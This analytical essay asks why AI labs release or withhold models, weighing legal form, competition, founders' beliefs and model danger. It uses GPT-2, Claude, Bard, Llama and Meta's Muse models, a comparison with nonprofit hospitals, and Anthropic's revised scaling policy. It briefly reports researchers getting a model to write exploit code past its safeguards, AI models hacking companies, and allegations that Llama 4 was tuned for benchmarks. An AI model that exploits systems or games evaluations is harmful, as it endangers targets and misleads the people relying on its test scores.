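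The order followed a report by Amazon researchers who got Fable 5 to identify several flaws and to write code that exploited one of them. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), every model the company tested could write the same code, including much weaker ones already on sale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in this finding, but the government's own testing centre agreed that the safeguards were extremely strong. Officials lifted the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic added a classifier that blocked the reported method more than 99% of the time. Anthropic also promised to give the government earlier access to powerful models for testing.

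OpenAI announced GPT-5.6 while Fable 5 was still unavailable. *OpenAI acquiesces to White House worries about GPT 5.6* (Combs, 2026) quotes the company as saying that it was starting with a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. Quartz (2026) reported that there were 20 partners and that Sam Altman had told staff the government was approving access customer by customer. OpenAI said that this was not how it preferred to release models. The general release followed on 9 July (Holmberg, 2026, *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay*).

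Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that, according to a White House official, OpenAI had not needed permission. That may be formally correct, but OpenAI had just seen the government force a rival's best models off the market. According to The Information, Altman told employees that complying was the best way to release GPT-5.6 widely as soon as possible. The model's danger still affected the launch, but through officials' judgement rather than OpenAI's. The limited launch is therefore poor evidence of OpenAI's own caution, and crediting it to the company's nonprofit parent would be a mistake.

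## Why the four early cases cannot decide between the views

People who argue about release caution usually cite OpenAI's GPT-2, Anthropic's first Claude, Google's Bard and Meta's Llama. The four labs differed in so many ways that it is as easy to credit the wrong cause in these cases as it is with GPT-5.6.

| | GPT-2 (2019) | Claude (2022) | Bard (2023) | Llama (2023) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
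| Legal form | Nonprofit, with a capped-profit company from March | PBC, before its trust existed | Part of a listed company whose founders have extra votes | Listed company whose founder has most of the votes |
| Competitive position | No product and no customers to lose | Challenger with no product yet | Incumbent facing a new threat | Challenger in chatbots with a large advertising business |
| Leaders' stated beliefs | Safety would require publishing less | AI would transform the world and a race would be dangerous | A large company must be more careful than a startup | Openness speeds up progress and improves safety |
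| Perceived danger | Fake news, spam and impersonation | A race between labs, more than misuse | False and offensive answers | Misuse, which Meta thought manageable |
| Outcome | Staged release over nine months, ending with open weights | No release that year | Public launch within four months of ChatGPT | Weights for approved researchers, then for almost anyone |

Legal form seems to explain the release decisions in the table well. OpenAI and Anthropic had a mission written into their legal form and held their models back, while Google and Meta had no such duty and released theirs. OpenAI eventually published GPT-2's weights, but a supporter of this view can answer that a nonprofit has no sales to protect.

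Competitive position can explain the same four outcomes. OpenAI had little to lose by waiting in 2019. Google launched when a rival threatened its search business, and Meta lost little by giving away a model because it earned its money from advertising. Anthropic fits less well, since a challenger had good reason to launch first. But it wasn't ready to serve a large public, and it launched a few months after ChatGPT had shown that many people wanted to use a chatbot.

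Leaders' beliefs could explain the outcomes. Several of the same people worked on GPT-2 and Claude and worried about both, while Google's leaders worried more about the company's reputation, and Meta's founder, Mark Zuckerberg, thought openness was good for everyone. Perceived danger also fits if it means the danger a model adds to what the public already has, because Bard and Llama came out after ChatGPT, while GPT-2 and Claude came before it.

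### More causes than cases

*The Comparative Method* (Collier, 1993) discusses this difficulty using the political scientist Arend Lijphart's phrase "many variables, small N", where N is the number of cases. As the number of possible causes approaches the number of cases, it quickly becomes harder to distinguish between the causes by comparing cases. Four causes that are each present or absent can combine in 16 ways, and four labs can show at most four of those combinations.

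Legal form and belief are even harder to separate, because they coincide in all four cases. The two labs with a mission in their legal form were also the two whose leaders had said that releasing AI too freely could be dangerous, so no statistical method can separate the effects of legal form and belief using these cases alone.

A perfect match between a trait and the labs' release decisions can also be a coincidence. Two of the labs held back and two released. If two of the four labs share a trait at random, there is a one-in-six chance that they are the two that held back. Someone who tried five unrelated traits like this would find at least one perfect match about 60% of the time. Headquarters in San Francisco is a perfect match, since OpenAI and Anthropic were based there and Google and Meta were not. Being small and young is another, although Google itself argued that startups can take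 more risks than large companies, which would lead us to expect the opposite result.

*Small N's and big conclusions* (Lieberson, 1991) lists four assumptions needed to infer a cause from a few cases in this way. The cause must always produce its effect rather than just make it more likely, there must be only one cause, its effect must not depend on anything else, and everything must be measured correctly. Release decisions probably violate all four. For example, a safety committee might make a large difference only when a rival puts pressure on the company.

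### How the cases came about

Founders choose their lab's legal form, so form and caution could be correlated even if form had no effect on caution. Founders who fear AI are more likely both to set up a company with a protected mission and to hold back a model. Anthropic's founders, for example, held their beliefs about AI before they started the company.

The four cases are also famous, two of them because of their outcome. In *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, Geddes shows that choosing cases by their outcome biases the conclusions. She tested the arguments of three well-known studies in comparative politics on cases selected without regard to the outcome, and each time she reached a different conclusion from the original study.

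The choice of cases matters as much here. Hugging Face, a private company, declined to release a chatbot model in 2019, but few people cite that decision. Google kept Meena and LaMDA from the general public for almost three years. If Meena rather than Bard had become the standard example of Google's conduct, a listed company would be among the cautious labs, and legal form would no longer match the outcomes.

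Another weakness is that the entries for belief and danger depend on what leaders said, sometimes years later. Leaders who explain a past decision tend to cite a belief that fits it, so beliefs will seem to predict decisions even when they did not cause them. OpenAI's 2018 charter avoids this problem, but Anthropic's published explanations for withholding Claude do not.

### Where the views make different predictions

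Lijphart suggested three remedies: finding more cases, considering fewer causes, and comparing cases that are alike in most respects but differ in the one being studied. Comparing a single lab at two dates is often a good way to do the last of these, because much about the lab stays the same.

| Situation | If legal form decides | If competitive position decides | If leaders' beliefs decide | If the model's danger decides |
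| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A rival threatens a lab; owners and leaders stay | No change | Faster release | No change, unless leaders now think waiting is pointless | No change for an equally dangerous model |
| The legal form or owners change; leaders stay | Caution changes | No change | No change | No change |
| The leaders change; legal form stays | No change | No change | Caution changes | No change |
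| Labs with different legal forms have equally dangerous models and similar positions | Different releases | Similar releases | Different releases only if the leaders disagree | Similar releases |

Google's reversal after ChatGPT is the best early example of a change in competitive position alone, and it favours the competition view. OpenAI's change of legal form in 2019 is a weak test, because the nonprofit kept control and OpenAI still had little to lose by waiting. In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic treated models of similar hacking ability differently, which is evidence against danger being the only cause. That case barely tests the effect of legal form, because both companies were public benefit corporations with a body meant to protect the mission.

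Such tests seldom isolate one cause. A lab that catches up with its rivals usually does so with a more capable model, so its competitive position and the danger posed by its model change together. A new legal form usually brings new investors, and sometimes new directors. More than one view can also be partly right. For example, legal form might protect a cautious decision only when the lab has little to lose by waiting.

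### Nonprofit hospitals among for-profit competitors

American hospitals allow a much larger comparison. Nonprofits, for-profit companies and governments run thousands of hospitals, often in the same city and with many of the same services. Some services, such as heart surgery, usually make money, while others, such as emergency psychiatric care, usually lose it. Economists can therefore ask whether nonprofits behave differently from companies, and whether any difference persists when they compete.

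Horwitz and Nichols (2009), in *Hospital ownership and medical services*, studied how nonprofits respond when more of the hospitals around them are for-profit. Three theories of what nonprofits want predict different responses:

- If nonprofits are really profit-seekers that pass the gains to doctors or managers, their neighbours should make no difference.
- If they try to meet the needs of the whole community, they should offer more unprofitable services, to make up for what the companies leave out.
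- If they try to provide as much care of their own as they can afford, they should drift towards the companies' behaviour. For-profit neighbours attract the profitable patients, so the nonprofit has to add profitable services and drop unprofitable ones to break even.

An earlier version of the study, Horwitz and Nichols's *What Do Nonprofits Maximize?* (2007), covers 45 medical services at urban general hospitals from 1988 to 2005, with about 46,000 yearly observations. Horwitz and Nichols compared nonprofits in markets where for-profits had a share of more than 15% with nonprofits in markets where that share was under 10%. They adjusted for hospital size, market concentration, and the age, income and education of the people nearby.

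Nonprofit hospitals with many for-profit competitors were 4.8 percentage points more likely to offer open-heart surgery and 5.8 points more likely to offer MRI scans. They were 6.0 points less likely to offer emergency psychiatric care and 5.9 points less likely to offer treatment for HIV and AIDS. Only the third theory predicts this pattern. For-profit hospitals showed no consistent difference between the two kinds of market.

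Home health care and skilled nursing are especially useful cases because they changed from profitable to unprofitable during the study. Both were profitable from about 1993 to 1997, until the government cut what it paid for them. In the good years, nonprofits with many for-profit competitors were more likely than other nonprofits to offer these services. After the cuts, that difference disappeared or, in some versions of the analysis, nonprofits with many for-profit competitors stopped offering the services faster than other nonprofits did.

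For-profit companies may have settled where demand for profitable services was already high, so location rather than competition could explain the results. Horwitz and Nichols tested this by classifying each hospital by its competitors in the first year of its data, and the results hardly changed. But when they compared each city with itself over time, few results were statistically significant, partly because the for-profit share barely changed in most cities. They concluded that the patterns suggest an influence on nonprofits but cannot establish a cause.

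Hospitals' legal form still had an effect despite competition. Healthcare Dive reports that Horwitz and Nichols later examined about 2,500 urban hospitals from 2004 to 2019 and found that nonprofits were 6.2 percentage points more likely than comparable for-profits to offer unprofitable services, and government hospitals 9 points more likely. All three types still preferred profitable services. For-profits were 31.5% more likely to offer a profitable service than an unprofitable one, nonprofits 27.3% and government hospitals 22.2%.

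The 6.2-point gap between nonprofits and for-profits is about as large as the earlier gap in emergency psychiatric care between nonprofits with many for-profit competitors and those with few. The comparison is rough because the two figures cover different years and services, but it suggests that a nonprofit's surroundings can matter about as much as its nonprofit status.

### Studies that find less effect

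Duggan (2000), in *Hospital Ownership and Public Medical Spending*, reached a harsher conclusion, judging private nonprofits no more altruistic than for-profits. He studied a change in public funding that paid California's hospitals several billion dollars and gave them a stronger reason to treat poor patients. The change came from outside the hospitals, so he could compare how different owners responded to the same new incentive. Private nonprofits responded to the money as strongly as for-profits did. The extra spending did not improve the health of poor patients.

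His result is compatible with the other studies if nonprofits keep some unprofitable services but pursue new money as eagerly as other organizations do. If the same holds for AI labs, a mission would help a lab keep an existing practice more than it would help the lab turn down a large new opportunity.

Hospitals that change their legal form provide another test. Karen Joynt, John Orav and Ashish Jha compared 237 hospitals that became for-profit between 2003 and 2010 with 631 others, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospital for-profit conversion doesn’t mean lower quality, study finds*. They looked at the two years before and the two years after each conversion. Profit margins improved, but The Incidental Economist's *What happens when hospitals flip to for-profit status?* reports no difference in quality, death rates or the proportion of poor or minority patients. In Harvard's *Hospitals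 converting to for-profit status show better financial health* (2014), Jha called the focus on legal status "a distraction" if the aim is better care. But two years may be too short for an owner's priorities to affect patients, and the study did not measure which services a hospital chose to offer.

An owner's particular mission may matter more than its nonprofit status. *Mission vs. Margin* (Schulte, Staiger and colleagues, 2025) followed 707 independent hospitals that joined larger hospital systems, 76 of them Catholic. Compared with hospitals that stayed independent, those that joined Catholic systems became 10.4 percentage points more likely to offer chaplaincy and 4.0 points more likely to offer charity care. Hospitals that joined other systems showed no change in either. Changes in costs and staffing were similar for both groups, and translation services and community outreach did not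 change significantly in either group.

Catholic hospital systems have 77 written directives and employ people to see that staff follow them. A specific rule with someone to enforce it may therefore affect conduct more than a general duty to the public. The evidence is modest, because the increases in chaplaincy and charity care were no longer statistically significant when Schulte and colleagues used an older statistical method.

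### How far hospitals resemble AI labs

Nonprofit hospitals, like mission-bound labs, need a great deal of money, compete with companies that can ignore unprofitable work, and serve customers who find it hard to judge quality or safety for themselves. Hospitals are the better subject in one respect, because many nonprofit hospitals are far older than their present managers, so the founders' beliefs are less likely to be the hidden cause of what the hospital does today.

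But keeping a psychiatric ward open is a different kind of sacrifice from delaying a model. The ward loses a fairly predictable amount each year, and the hospital can reopen it after closing it. A lab that waits may lose its lead permanently, and published weights cannot be taken back. Competition between hospitals is also local and slow. Nonprofits made up 64.5% of urban general hospitals in 1988 and 65.2% in 2005. The leading AI labs can change places within months.

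Hospitals also work under detailed regulation, and the law sometimes forbids them to turn away patients who cannot pay, which limits how much ownership could affect their behavior. AI labs have had more freedom over what they release, so legal form could have a larger effect on them, but so could competition. Nonprofit hospitals have no shareholders, whereas OpenAI and Anthropic both have outside investors. If nonprofit hospitals yield to competitive pressure even without investors pressing them for profit, labs with investors will probably find it at least as hard to resist.

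## Meta's open and closed models under one controlling founder

Mark Zuckerberg, who founded Meta as Facebook in 2004, has held a majority of its votes throughout the period since 2023. During that time, Meta's standing among AI labs has changed several times, and so has its release policy. It published the weights of its best models, stopped, and then started publishing some again. Since control of the company stayed the same, ownership alone can't explain these policy changes.

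### Zuckerberg's votes

Meta has two classes of shares. Class A shares, which the public buys, carry one vote each, and Class B shares carry ten. The table uses figures for 1 April 2026 from Meta's *Proxy Statement* (2026), which Meta sent to shareholders before their annual meeting.

| | Shares | Votes |
| --- | --- | --- |
| All Class A | 2,196,045,588 | 2,196,045,588 |
| All Class B | 342,377,716 | 3,423,777,160 |
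| Both classes | 2,538,423,304 | 5,619,822,748 |
| Zuckerberg's holdings | 342,463,325 | 3,418,879,127 |
| Zuckerberg's percentage | 13.5% | 60.8% |

Class B shares generally turn into Class A shares when their owner sells them. Zuckerberg could therefore sell about 110 million shares, almost a third of what he holds, and still have just over half the votes while owning about 9% of the stock.

Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of Meta's shareholder votes, so he can elect every director by himself. He is also chairman and chief executive, so an executive who disagrees with him about a release can argue or resign, but can appeal only to people he can replace. Meta points out that all the other directors are independent under Nasdaq's rules, which means they have no significant ties to the company. They still need his votes every year to keep their seats.

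Other shareholders have repeatedly tried to reduce Zuckerberg's control. In May 2026 a proposal to give every share one vote received 26.5% of the vote, according to *Meta AGM Results* (corpgov). If Zuckerberg cast all his votes against it, more than three-quarters of the other votes were in favour, based on the turnout Meta (2026) reported. Peggy Alford, who chairs the committee that reviews the share structure, would have won only 56.3% of the vote without his support.

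Investors have also lost votes about AI. The Illinois State Treasurer's *Notice of Exempt Solicitation* (2026) estimates that a failed 2024 proposal for a report on the risk of misinformation from generative AI won most of the Class A votes. The treasurer was campaigning for a related proposal, and the estimate assumes that Zuckerberg voted as the board recommended, which is very likely. The vote complicates the idea that founders protect a lab from impatient shareholders, because these shareholders wanted more attention to harm and the founder's votes defeated their proposal.

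### The Llama releases, 2023 to 2025

When Meta announced LLaMA in February 2023, OpenAI's ChatGPT already had millions of users and Meta had no successful chatbot. LLaMA came in four sizes, the largest with 65 billion parameters. Meta said it wanted to let researchers without huge computing budgets study why such models produce biased or false text. To limit misuse, it granted access case by case and forbade commercial use.

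The copy that appeared online in early March made those limits almost ineffective. Meta asked websites to remove the files, but people had already downloaded them. In June, two US senators, Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley, wrote to Zuckerberg asking how Meta had assessed the risk that people would use LLaMA for fraud, harassment and malware.

Six weeks after that letter, Meta published Llama 2 for commercial use. Some legal and policy staff had worried about misuse and about provoking regulators, while researchers, including Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, had argued for openness. Zuckerberg sided with the researchers. Public accounts of the argument come mostly from interviews and press reports after the release, when openness had made Meta popular with developers, so they may make his choice look more farsighted than it did at the time. Still, this is the clearest case in which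 his authority settled a release decision that divided the company.

The Llama 2 licence shows that Meta was thinking about competitors as well as developers. Any company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Llama 2 came out had to ask Meta for permission to use it, which Meta could refuse. Most of the very few companies that large were rivals such as Google. The licence also barred people from using Llama 2's output to improve other language models.

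Meta also showed some caution when it released Llama 2. It held back the version with 34 billion parameters because it had not had enough time to test that model for harmful behaviour. The delay was only a small setback for Meta, since it published a larger version and two smaller ones the same day.

By July 2024 Meta had almost caught up with the best closed models, by Raschka's measure. Its Llama 3.1 405B, which has 405 billion parameters, was the strongest open model at the time. Meta published the model's weights and relaxed the licence so that developers could use its output to train other models.

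Zuckerberg explained the decision in an essay, *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*. He argued that Meta's business, which earned its money from advertising, did not depend on selling access to models as OpenAI's did. He wrote that "releasing Llama doesn't undercut our revenue, sustainability, or ability to invest in research", which TechCrunch quoted the following year in *Zuckerberg signals Meta won’t open source all of its ‘superintelligence’ AI models*. He also resented that Apple's control of the iPhone had limited what Meta could build, and he believed that if developers everywhere used Llama, no competitor could limit Meta in the same way with AI. He thought the field was so competitive that publishing any one model gave rivals little advantage.

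Zuckerberg argued that open models were safer because outsiders could examine them and find their faults. He expected large institutions to be able to stop malicious people who had the same models but less computing power. He also doubted that closed labs could keep foreign spies from stealing their weights, in which case keeping the weights secret would mainly deprive friendly users of them.

In the same essay, he predicted that Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry in 2025. Meta published two versions of Llama 4 that April, but they disappointed developers. Meta had entered a specially tuned, unreleased version in a popular public ranking. *Life After Llama* also recounts critics' allegations that the training data contained answers to benchmark questions. Meta denied having trained on test sets. Meta previewed a much larger version called Behemoth but kept postponing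 its release.

### From "careful" to closed

Zuckerberg responded to Llama 4 by rebuilding Meta's AI research. In June 2025 the company spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in Scale AI, which supplies training data, and hired its co-founder Alexandr Wang to run a new group, Meta Superintelligence Labs. Meta offered some researchers pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

On 30 July Zuckerberg wrote in Meta's short statement *Personal Superintelligence* that AI systems that surpass people would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open source". Fortune's Nolan (2025), in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*, read this as a sign that Meta might be preparing to publish less. The technology writer M.G. Siegler was blunter: "Bye bye open source." Meta replied that its position had not changed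 and that it had never published everything it built.

Some evidence supports that reply. In an April 2024 podcast, while Meta was publishing its best models, Zuckerberg said it would stop if a model gained a new kind of ability that made publishing irresponsible. In February 2025, Meta published a framework promising not to release a model that posed a high risk of catastrophic harm unless it could first reduce the risk. Both commitments came before Llama 4 failed, so he did not invent the safety condition to excuse a commercial retreat. But the later 2025 statement did not identify any ability that Meta's models had gained since those commitments, and the visible change over that period was in Meta's rank.

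Meta retreated from open release in April 2026. Two days before the launch of Muse Spark, the first model from Wang's group, Axios reported that Meta planned to publish versions of its new models eventually but keep some of the largest private. Axios's sources said Meta wanted to keep some of the technology to itself and to be sure that publishing would not add new levels of risk. Meta said the first models were meant to help it catch up, and later ones to lead the industry.

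Meta released Muse Spark on 8 April without publishing its weights. *Meta's new model is Muse Spark* (Willison, 2026) described it as Meta's first model since Llama 4, about a year earlier. Selected developers could use it through a private API trial, and anyone with a Facebook or Instagram account could use it on Meta's website. In Meta's own tests, it beat every other model on two benchmarks. It scored 42.8% on HealthBench Hard, a set of difficult medical questions, against 40.1% for OpenAI's GPT-5.4. On DeepSearchQA, which tests research on the web, it scored 74.8% against 73.7% for Claude Opus 4.6. These two narrow leads don't show that Meta had become a leading lab, but it was plainly closer than it had been with Llama 4.

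Meta does not seem to have released a new open Llama model that month. Besides Willison's description, the best evidence is Zuckerberg's promise in August that Meta would "resume" releasing open models. He probably would not have said "resume" if Meta had released one in April. Meta's October list of its current models contains only the Muse family.

### The return to open weights

On 10 August 2026 Meta published the weights of Muse Glimmer, a model small enough to run on a laptop. It has 30 billion parameters, and its Apache 2.0 licence lets people use, change and sell it with few conditions, according to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026). Meta trained it on the outputs of a larger model, Muse Spark, a method called distillation. Verdict reports that Meta assessed Glimmer for open release under its safety framework.

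Meta also promised to publish the weights of "a version" of Muse Spark 1.2 in the coming weeks, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). This was a bigger commitment because Muse Spark 1.2 was then Meta's most advanced model. *Meta Reopens Its Models*, by the consultancy Futurum Group, noted that the wording left Meta room to withhold. It added that businesses would find it hard to plan around a supplier that had changed its licensing policy twice within six months.

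Meta kept the promise on 15 October, 66 days after making it. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) announced that anyone could download the weights, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) identifies the model as the one Meta had promised. Muse Spark Open has 816 billion parameters, uses 42 billion of them at a time, and can run on two powerful desktop computers. Its licence has what Meta calls "limited commercial terms", under which many developers pay nothing.

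Meta released Muse Wonder three days before it opened Muse Spark 1.2, and acknowledged that Wonder was more capable, according to AiSeek's *Meta Releases Muse Spark Open* (2026). AiSeek counts Muse Spark Open as the second open model in the Muse series, after Glimmer, so Meta had evidently not published Wonder's weights. xAI likewise published Grok 2.5 only after it had released a stronger model.

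Meta gave the open version extra safety training and reported that the model met its framework's thresholds for release. However, users can remove the safety training, and Meta recommended tools for further training in its announcement. Meta also published the weights before its full evaluation report, although it could not take them back if the report revealed a problem.

Meta's commercial reasons for returning to open models differed from those of 2024. The return looks partly like an attempt to regain momentum after Meta's recent models fell short of OpenAI's and Anthropic's, and to reassure investors (Nolan, 2026, *Meta launches new open-weight AI models*). eWeek's *Meta Reopens AI Models as Zuckerberg Warns Against 'Closed' AI* points to pressure from fast-improving open models by DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

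Meta also wanted the US government to loosen restrictions on training data and protect distillation. Zuckerberg asked for both in August, arguing that American open models could not otherwise beat Chinese ones. The request is more persuasive coming from a company that publishes such models.

### Zuckerberg's safety argument and his critics

Zuckerberg set out his case in Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay of about 6,500 words that he published on the day of the Glimmer release. He told Axios that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks others discussed. In his view, no single AI system can serve everyone, because people's values conflict. He concludes that safety has to come from many people and institutions with powerful AI who can check one another, as in a democracy or a market.

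He used hacking as an example. He argued that if only one person had an AI with superhuman hacking skill, that person could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, defenders would use theirs to repair the world's software, making it safer than it is now. He cited Hugging Face, which had relied on open models to patch flaws after a security incident.

The argument is stronger for the long run than for the weeks after a release. In Landolt and colleagues' game, giving attackers and defenders a better model at the same time lengthened the attackers' lead. Zuckerberg partly concedes this by proposing that labs give the government unfinished versions of new models during training, so that it can secure critical systems without delaying the public release. This might protect power stations and banks, but it would do less for the many small organisations that also run vulnerable software.

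He was more tentative about biological weapons. He wrote that malicious people have had access to harmful compounds for decades but few have used them, perhaps because there is little money in it. He wanted governments to control physical materials rather than knowledge, and said labs should change their approach if harmful cases emerged. Waiting for such cases is workable for a model behind an API but much weaker for open weights, because by then the model would be on thousands of computers.

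Anthony Aguirre was among the critics who thought Zuckerberg had not fully accounted for the risks. He runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns against dangerous AI, and Chan and Ortutay of the Associated Press quoted him in *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk* (2026). AI models, including one of Meta's, had recently hacked other companies at least three times, and Aguirre asked why Meta believed anyone could control something far more capable. He wanted governments to pause the development of advanced AI. His objection is to building such systems, whether or not a lab publishes them, so it does not favor either open or closed releases.

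Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, agreed with Zuckerberg that open models matter for safety. He told Chan and Ortutay that organisations need shared access to AI to protect things like voting systems from hackers. But he thought that only Meta would benefit if everyone used Meta's models, even fully open ones, and he wanted open models to have support from sources other than large companies.

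Lane's objection also bears on Zuckerberg's sincerity. If he feared concentrated power above all, one would expect him to publish his strongest model, or at least to say when he would, but Meta kept the weights of Muse Wonder private. Zuckerberg could answer that he promised wide access to AI, which a free app provides, and that he promised to publish only some of the models. That is a fair reading of his words, but users of a free app depend on Meta in a way that people with their own copy of the model do not.

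### Rank, reasons and control

The table sets Meta's rank at each decision beside the reasons it gave publicly or, for April 2026, that Axios' sources reported.

| Date | Decision | Meta's rank | Commercial reason | Safety reason |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| February 2023 | LLaMA weights for approved researchers | Well behind OpenAI | None | Let researchers study faults; limit misuse |
| July 2023 | Llama 2 weights for almost anyone | Behind GPT-4 | More developers build on it | More people find and fix faults |
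| July 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B weights published | Close to the leaders | Meta does not depend on selling access | Outside scrutiny; defenders have more computers |
| April 2025 | Two Llama 4 models published | Falling behind | Much as in 2024 | Much as in 2024 |
| July 2025 | Warning that Meta will be careful | Behind and rebuilding | None | New risks from superintelligence |
| April 2026 | Muse Spark kept closed | Catching up | Keep some technology private | Avoid adding new risks |
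| August 2026 | Muse Glimmer published; Muse Spark 1.2 promised | Behind OpenAI and Anthropic | American alternative to Chinese models | Concentrated power is the greater danger |
| October 2026 | Muse Spark Open published | Meta already has a stronger model | Wide access | Extra training; thresholds met |

Zuckerberg controlled Meta throughout, so his control cannot explain why it published models in one year and withheld them in another. Meta's rank among AI labs does not explain it neatly either. Meta published Llama 3.1 405B, the model that brought it closest to the leaders, and closed Muse Spark a year after Llama 4 had left Meta well behind. If labs opened up when they fell behind and closed as they caught up, Meta should have been most tempted to withhold Llama 3.1 405B.

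Competitive position explains Meta's choices better if it is measured by the income a lab expects to lose by publishing a model. In 2024 Meta sold almost no access to its models. By the second half of 2026 it was charging developers for its Model API, at a cent per picture for its image model, and selling plans for a programming tool, Muse Code. A company that hopes to lead and to charge for its models has a reason to keep its best model closed and publish those it has replaced. The weakness of this explanation is that Meta had already kept Muse Spark closed when the model's API was still in a private trial, so the explanation relies on sales that Meta only hoped for.

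Zuckerberg's statements suggest that his commercial expectations changed. In 2024 he wrote that publishing a model gave away little of value. In August 2026, while discussing competition between countries, he wrote that people always want the most advanced model, so "even a two-month advantage is incredibly valuable". Meta published Muse Spark 1.2 at least nine weeks after putting the closed version on the market. The delay may be a coincidence, but it is about as long as a company would wait if it wanted to keep a two-month advantage and still publish the model.

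The danger of the models explains less about Meta's decisions on what to publish. Meta withheld Muse Spark in April and published a newer, more capable version in October. If the first was too dangerous to publish, the second should have been too, unless Meta had found much better safeguards or strong open models from China had made withholding pointless. Meta added safety training, but it has not described anything that stops people from removing that training.

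Zuckerberg's general belief about openness changed least. In 2023, 2024 and 2026 he argued that openness makes AI safer, and from 2024 onwards he also accepted that some models might be too dangerous to publish. Together, these views can justify either releasing or withholding a model, so they cannot be used to predict which models Meta will open. They probably explain why Meta returned to open weights at all. Amazon, which has a similar mix of listed shares and large existing businesses, published no major language model until December 2026.

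Only four months separated Meta's closed Muse Spark from Glimmer. Zuckerberg's majority of the votes might explain how quickly the company changed course, since he needed nobody's consent. But Google moved about as fast on chatbots, and Alibaba on open flagships, without a founder in his position. The argument over Llama 2 shows that his authority could settle a dispute among executives. No investors are known to have tried to stop Meta from opening or closing a model, so his power to overrule them on a release remains untested.

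Meta is also an imperfect case of fixed leadership, because Zuckerberg's advisers changed. Wang arrived in 2025, and LeCun, the company's best-known advocate of openness, announced in November of that year that he was leaving. However, Axios reported that Wang also wanted an open American model for developers, so the change of advisers does not obviously explain the closed release.

### A role for the independent directors

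Zuckerberg wrote in August that nobody, including himself, should decide alone how superintelligence is released. Under the arrangement he announced, Meta's independent directors approve the safety criteria for releasing models and review whether each release meets them. He acknowledged that Meta was "founder-controlled" but said the chief executives of all the leading labs had extensive authority over releases. He urged other labs to adopt a similar arrangement.

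Futurum Group thought the arrangement seemed meant to reassure business customers by making openness depend on a process rather than on one executive's preference. It may reassure them if the directors publish criteria and Meta follows them for several years. But the criteria concern safety, so Meta can still keep a model that meets them closed for commercial reasons.

Meta's arrangement is weaker than that of OpenAI, whose safety committee can halt a release. Zuckerberg said the directors could approve criteria and review releases, but he did not say they could stop one. He can also replace any director who opposes him. Meta's announcement of Muse Spark Open cites the company's own framework and does not mention a review by the directors, so two months after he promised them a role, there was no public sign that they had used it. There would be better evidence of the directors' independence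 if they refused a release Zuckerberg wanted and he then voted to keep them at the next annual meeting.

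## Whether founders' beliefs can be separated from legal form

At Meta, release policy changed while the same founder kept control. The same people can also be compared under different legal forms, because several of those who worked on GPT-2 at OpenAI later founded or joined Anthropic. Their caution should have weakened when they left if it came from working for a lab that a nonprofit controlled, but not if it came from their beliefs.

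### Where the GPT-2 staff went

Dario Amodei was OpenAI's vice president of research and helped develop GPT-2 and GPT-3, according to Singju Post's *The Future of U.S. AI Leadership with Dario Amodei of Anthropic* (2025). Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director, publicly defended the staged release of GPT-2, and Amanda Askell co-wrote OpenAI's report on the release. All three were at Anthropic by the end of 2021, but others who had worked on GPT-2 made different choices.

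| People | Part in GPT-2 | Where they worked later | Release policy there |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dario Amodei, Jack Clark, Amanda Askell | Research, policy and the release report | Anthropic, a PBC | Sells access and keeps Claude's weights private |
| Irene Solaiman | Lead author of the release report | Hugging Face, a private company | Hosts open weights, some with limits on who may download them |
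| Ilya Sutskever | Co-author of the research paper | Safe Superintelligence, a private company | Said in 2024 that its first product would be a safe superintelligence |

The Anthropic group's record supports the view that founders' beliefs, rather than legal form, determine how cautiously a lab releases models. Its members held back GPT-2 and then another model in 2022. But they did not keep the whole GPT-2 policy, which ended with the release of the model's weights. Anthropic usually sells access to its models, which is closer to how OpenAI released GPT-3, and OpenAI also kept selling access.

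Solaiman and Sutskever both worked on GPT-2 but went to organisations with very different release policies, so that experience did not produce a single attitude to release. People also choose employers whose policies they like, so a match between a person's beliefs and a lab's conduct doesn't show which caused the other.

OpenAI stayed cautious in some ways after Anthropic's founders left. It kept a waiting list for its image generator DALL-E 2 from April to September 2022. It finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and spent more than six months testing and adjusting the model before releasing it. OpenAI's remaining staff may have shared the founders' worries, or the nonprofit's control may have helped to keep the company cautious.

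### The pledge Anthropic dropped in February 2026

Anthropic's founders put their beliefs into the Responsible Scaling Policy, which committed the company to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. Anthropic removed that commitment on 24 February 2026. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* notes that the company raised $30 billion in the same month, at a valuation of $380 billion.

The new version contained regular risk reports, outside review in certain cases, and a roadmap of safety goals that Anthropic called ambitious but nonbinding. It recast some safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry. According to the newsletter Memorandum, Anthropic would now consider a pause only if it was leading the field and the risk of catastrophe was material. A lab slightly behind the leader could therefore continue with a model it considered dangerous.

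Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic and its chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that if Anthropic alone paused, less careful companies would take the lead and the world would be no safer. The argument is coherent, but almost any lab in a race could make it, and the original pledge would have mattered most when competitors refused to stop.

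Anthropic was a PBC with the same founders before and after the change, so neither its legal form nor its founders can explain the timing. The previous version of the policy required the board to approve changes after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which gave the people meant to protect the mission a formal opportunity to object. Someone who attributes caution to founders' beliefs could answer that the founders had changed their minds about whether it would help to stop alone. They probably had, but Kaplan gave competitors' behaviour as the reason for the change.

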